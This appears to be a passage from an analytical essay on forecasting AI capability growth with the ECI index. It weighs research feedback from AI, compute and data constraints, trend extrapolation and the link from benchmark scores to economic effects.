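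That conclusion depends on numbers nobody has measured well. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. But a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

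Feedback below the threshold would still matter. With the 9% estimate, each unit of algorithmic improvement eventually leads to another 0.56 units, which lead to 0.32 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 units including the first. Some of this is already in the recent trend, so a forecaster who adds all of it to the trend would count that part twice.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that part to zero, overall efficiency would only double. That would add 4.5 ECI points, or about four months of progress at the recent rate.

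The most direct reason to raise the forecast would be a controlled comparison showing that each new ECI point adds about 15% to research output and that this gain holds over several generations of models. An increase in code output would not be enough. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody knows how much of it improved the next model. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing long timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. That is a useful warning sign, but Cunningham and colleagues show that even full automation might not accelerate progress if new ideas become harder to find.

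The index can also provide a trigger. If the trend is unchanged, the next half-year's gain has about a 10% chance of exceeding 12 points. Two such gains in a row would be good evidence of a faster trend.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that can't continue indefinitely. We can estimate how much a slowdown would matter from the figures Cunningham and colleagues use. If the ECI rises by 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute or in algorithmic efficiency, compute growth adds 9 to 10 points a year and a yearly tripling of efficiency adds 7. The total of 16 to 18 is somewhat above the actual trend, but close enough for a rough calculation.

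If training compute only doubled each year, its contribution would fall to 4.5 points and the ECI would grow about a third more slowly. The slowdown could be greater, because research cited in the paper suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. Developers who stopped scaling up would then also gain less from new algorithms. They also need computing power to run the experiments that lead to those algorithms.

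Compute growth could slow for lack of power, money or public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Companies may build elsewhere, so cancellations alone don't justify lowering a forecast, but a fall in total compute growth would. Global AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. If that lengthened to a year, and the compute used in training runs also grew more slowly, the forecaster should switch to the slower trend without waiting for benchmark scores to reflect the change.

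Waiting for the scores to show a slowdown would take too long. If the ECI's growth halved tomorrow, it would typically be about 18 months before the index fell below the 80% range for the old trend.

Data could become scarce too. Some researchers argue that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering the text used in early training may give only a one-off gain, whereas developers can keep producing new exercises for later training, perhaps with help from AI. Other researchers think better algorithms let models learn more from the same data. In a shortage, scores would probably stall first in fields that depend on scarce expert judgement, while still rising in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. If that gap widened over several model releases, the forecaster should lower the forecast for the stalling fields before lowering the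 whole index.

### Should the forecast stay close to the trend?

A forecaster can usually find a plausible reason for a trend to speed up or slow down. Farmer and Lafond found that technology costs were predictable enough for useful forecasts even without considering such reasons. The AI trend already reflects some help from AI and some shortages of chips and power, so an adjustment is justified only if one of these is changing. People's adjustments also have a mixed record on AI, and expert panels have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

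The sceptical case is that a steady trend may be weak evidence of what will sustain it. The ECI's recent growth occurred over a few years when spending, chips and staff all grew very fast. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by assuming steady growth, and they say that assumption would fail if feedback took hold. We would expect a smooth curve both just before such a change and if it never came. The technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data did not help design their own successors, so the forecast errors in that data may understate the risk.

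Both arguments are good, but they apply to forecasts of different lengths. Over 12 months, most of the relevant chips and models are already in use or on the way, and even if growth doubled halfway through, that would add only 7 points. The forecaster should stay close to the trend unless one of the triggers has occurred. Over 36 months, companies can build or cancel whole generations of data centres, and the research process itself may change. The forecaster should then treat the trend as one scenario and give it about half the weight.

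The 20% yearly chance of a change is the weakest number in that calculation. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The example's 24% chance of a doubling within three years is higher, but a doubling is a smaller change than a tripling. If the yearly chance of a change were 10%, the trend would keep 73% of the weight after three years, and if it were 30%, the trend would keep 34%.

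### A score and its practical effects

These weights apply to forecasts of the index. Forecasting what AI will do to jobs or output also requires an estimate of how scores relate to those effects, which adds its own error. If the effect of each ECI point could be half or twice the best estimate, the forecast effect would span a factor of four even if the ECI forecast were exactly right.

The relationship between benchmark scores and performance on other work can also change. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, AI needs only narrow abilities to speed up its own improvement. It could therefore get rapidly better at coding and optimisation, and raise scores on many benchmarks, while improving slowly at messier work. The researchers also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives.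 Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, but the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

AI researchers also distinguish between capability and deployment. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116. Since the previous survey, the first date had moved 13 years earlier and the second 48 years earlier, so forecasts of deployment seem even less stable than forecasts of capability.

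Different decisions therefore need different forecasts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that safety and security measures should be based on capabilities, while workforce policy can respond to observed effects such as lost jobs. Someone preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks may have to act on a benchmark trend, because attackers can use a new ability long before most businesses do. Someone planning retraining programmes should give the same trend much less weight and watch hiring and adoption directly.
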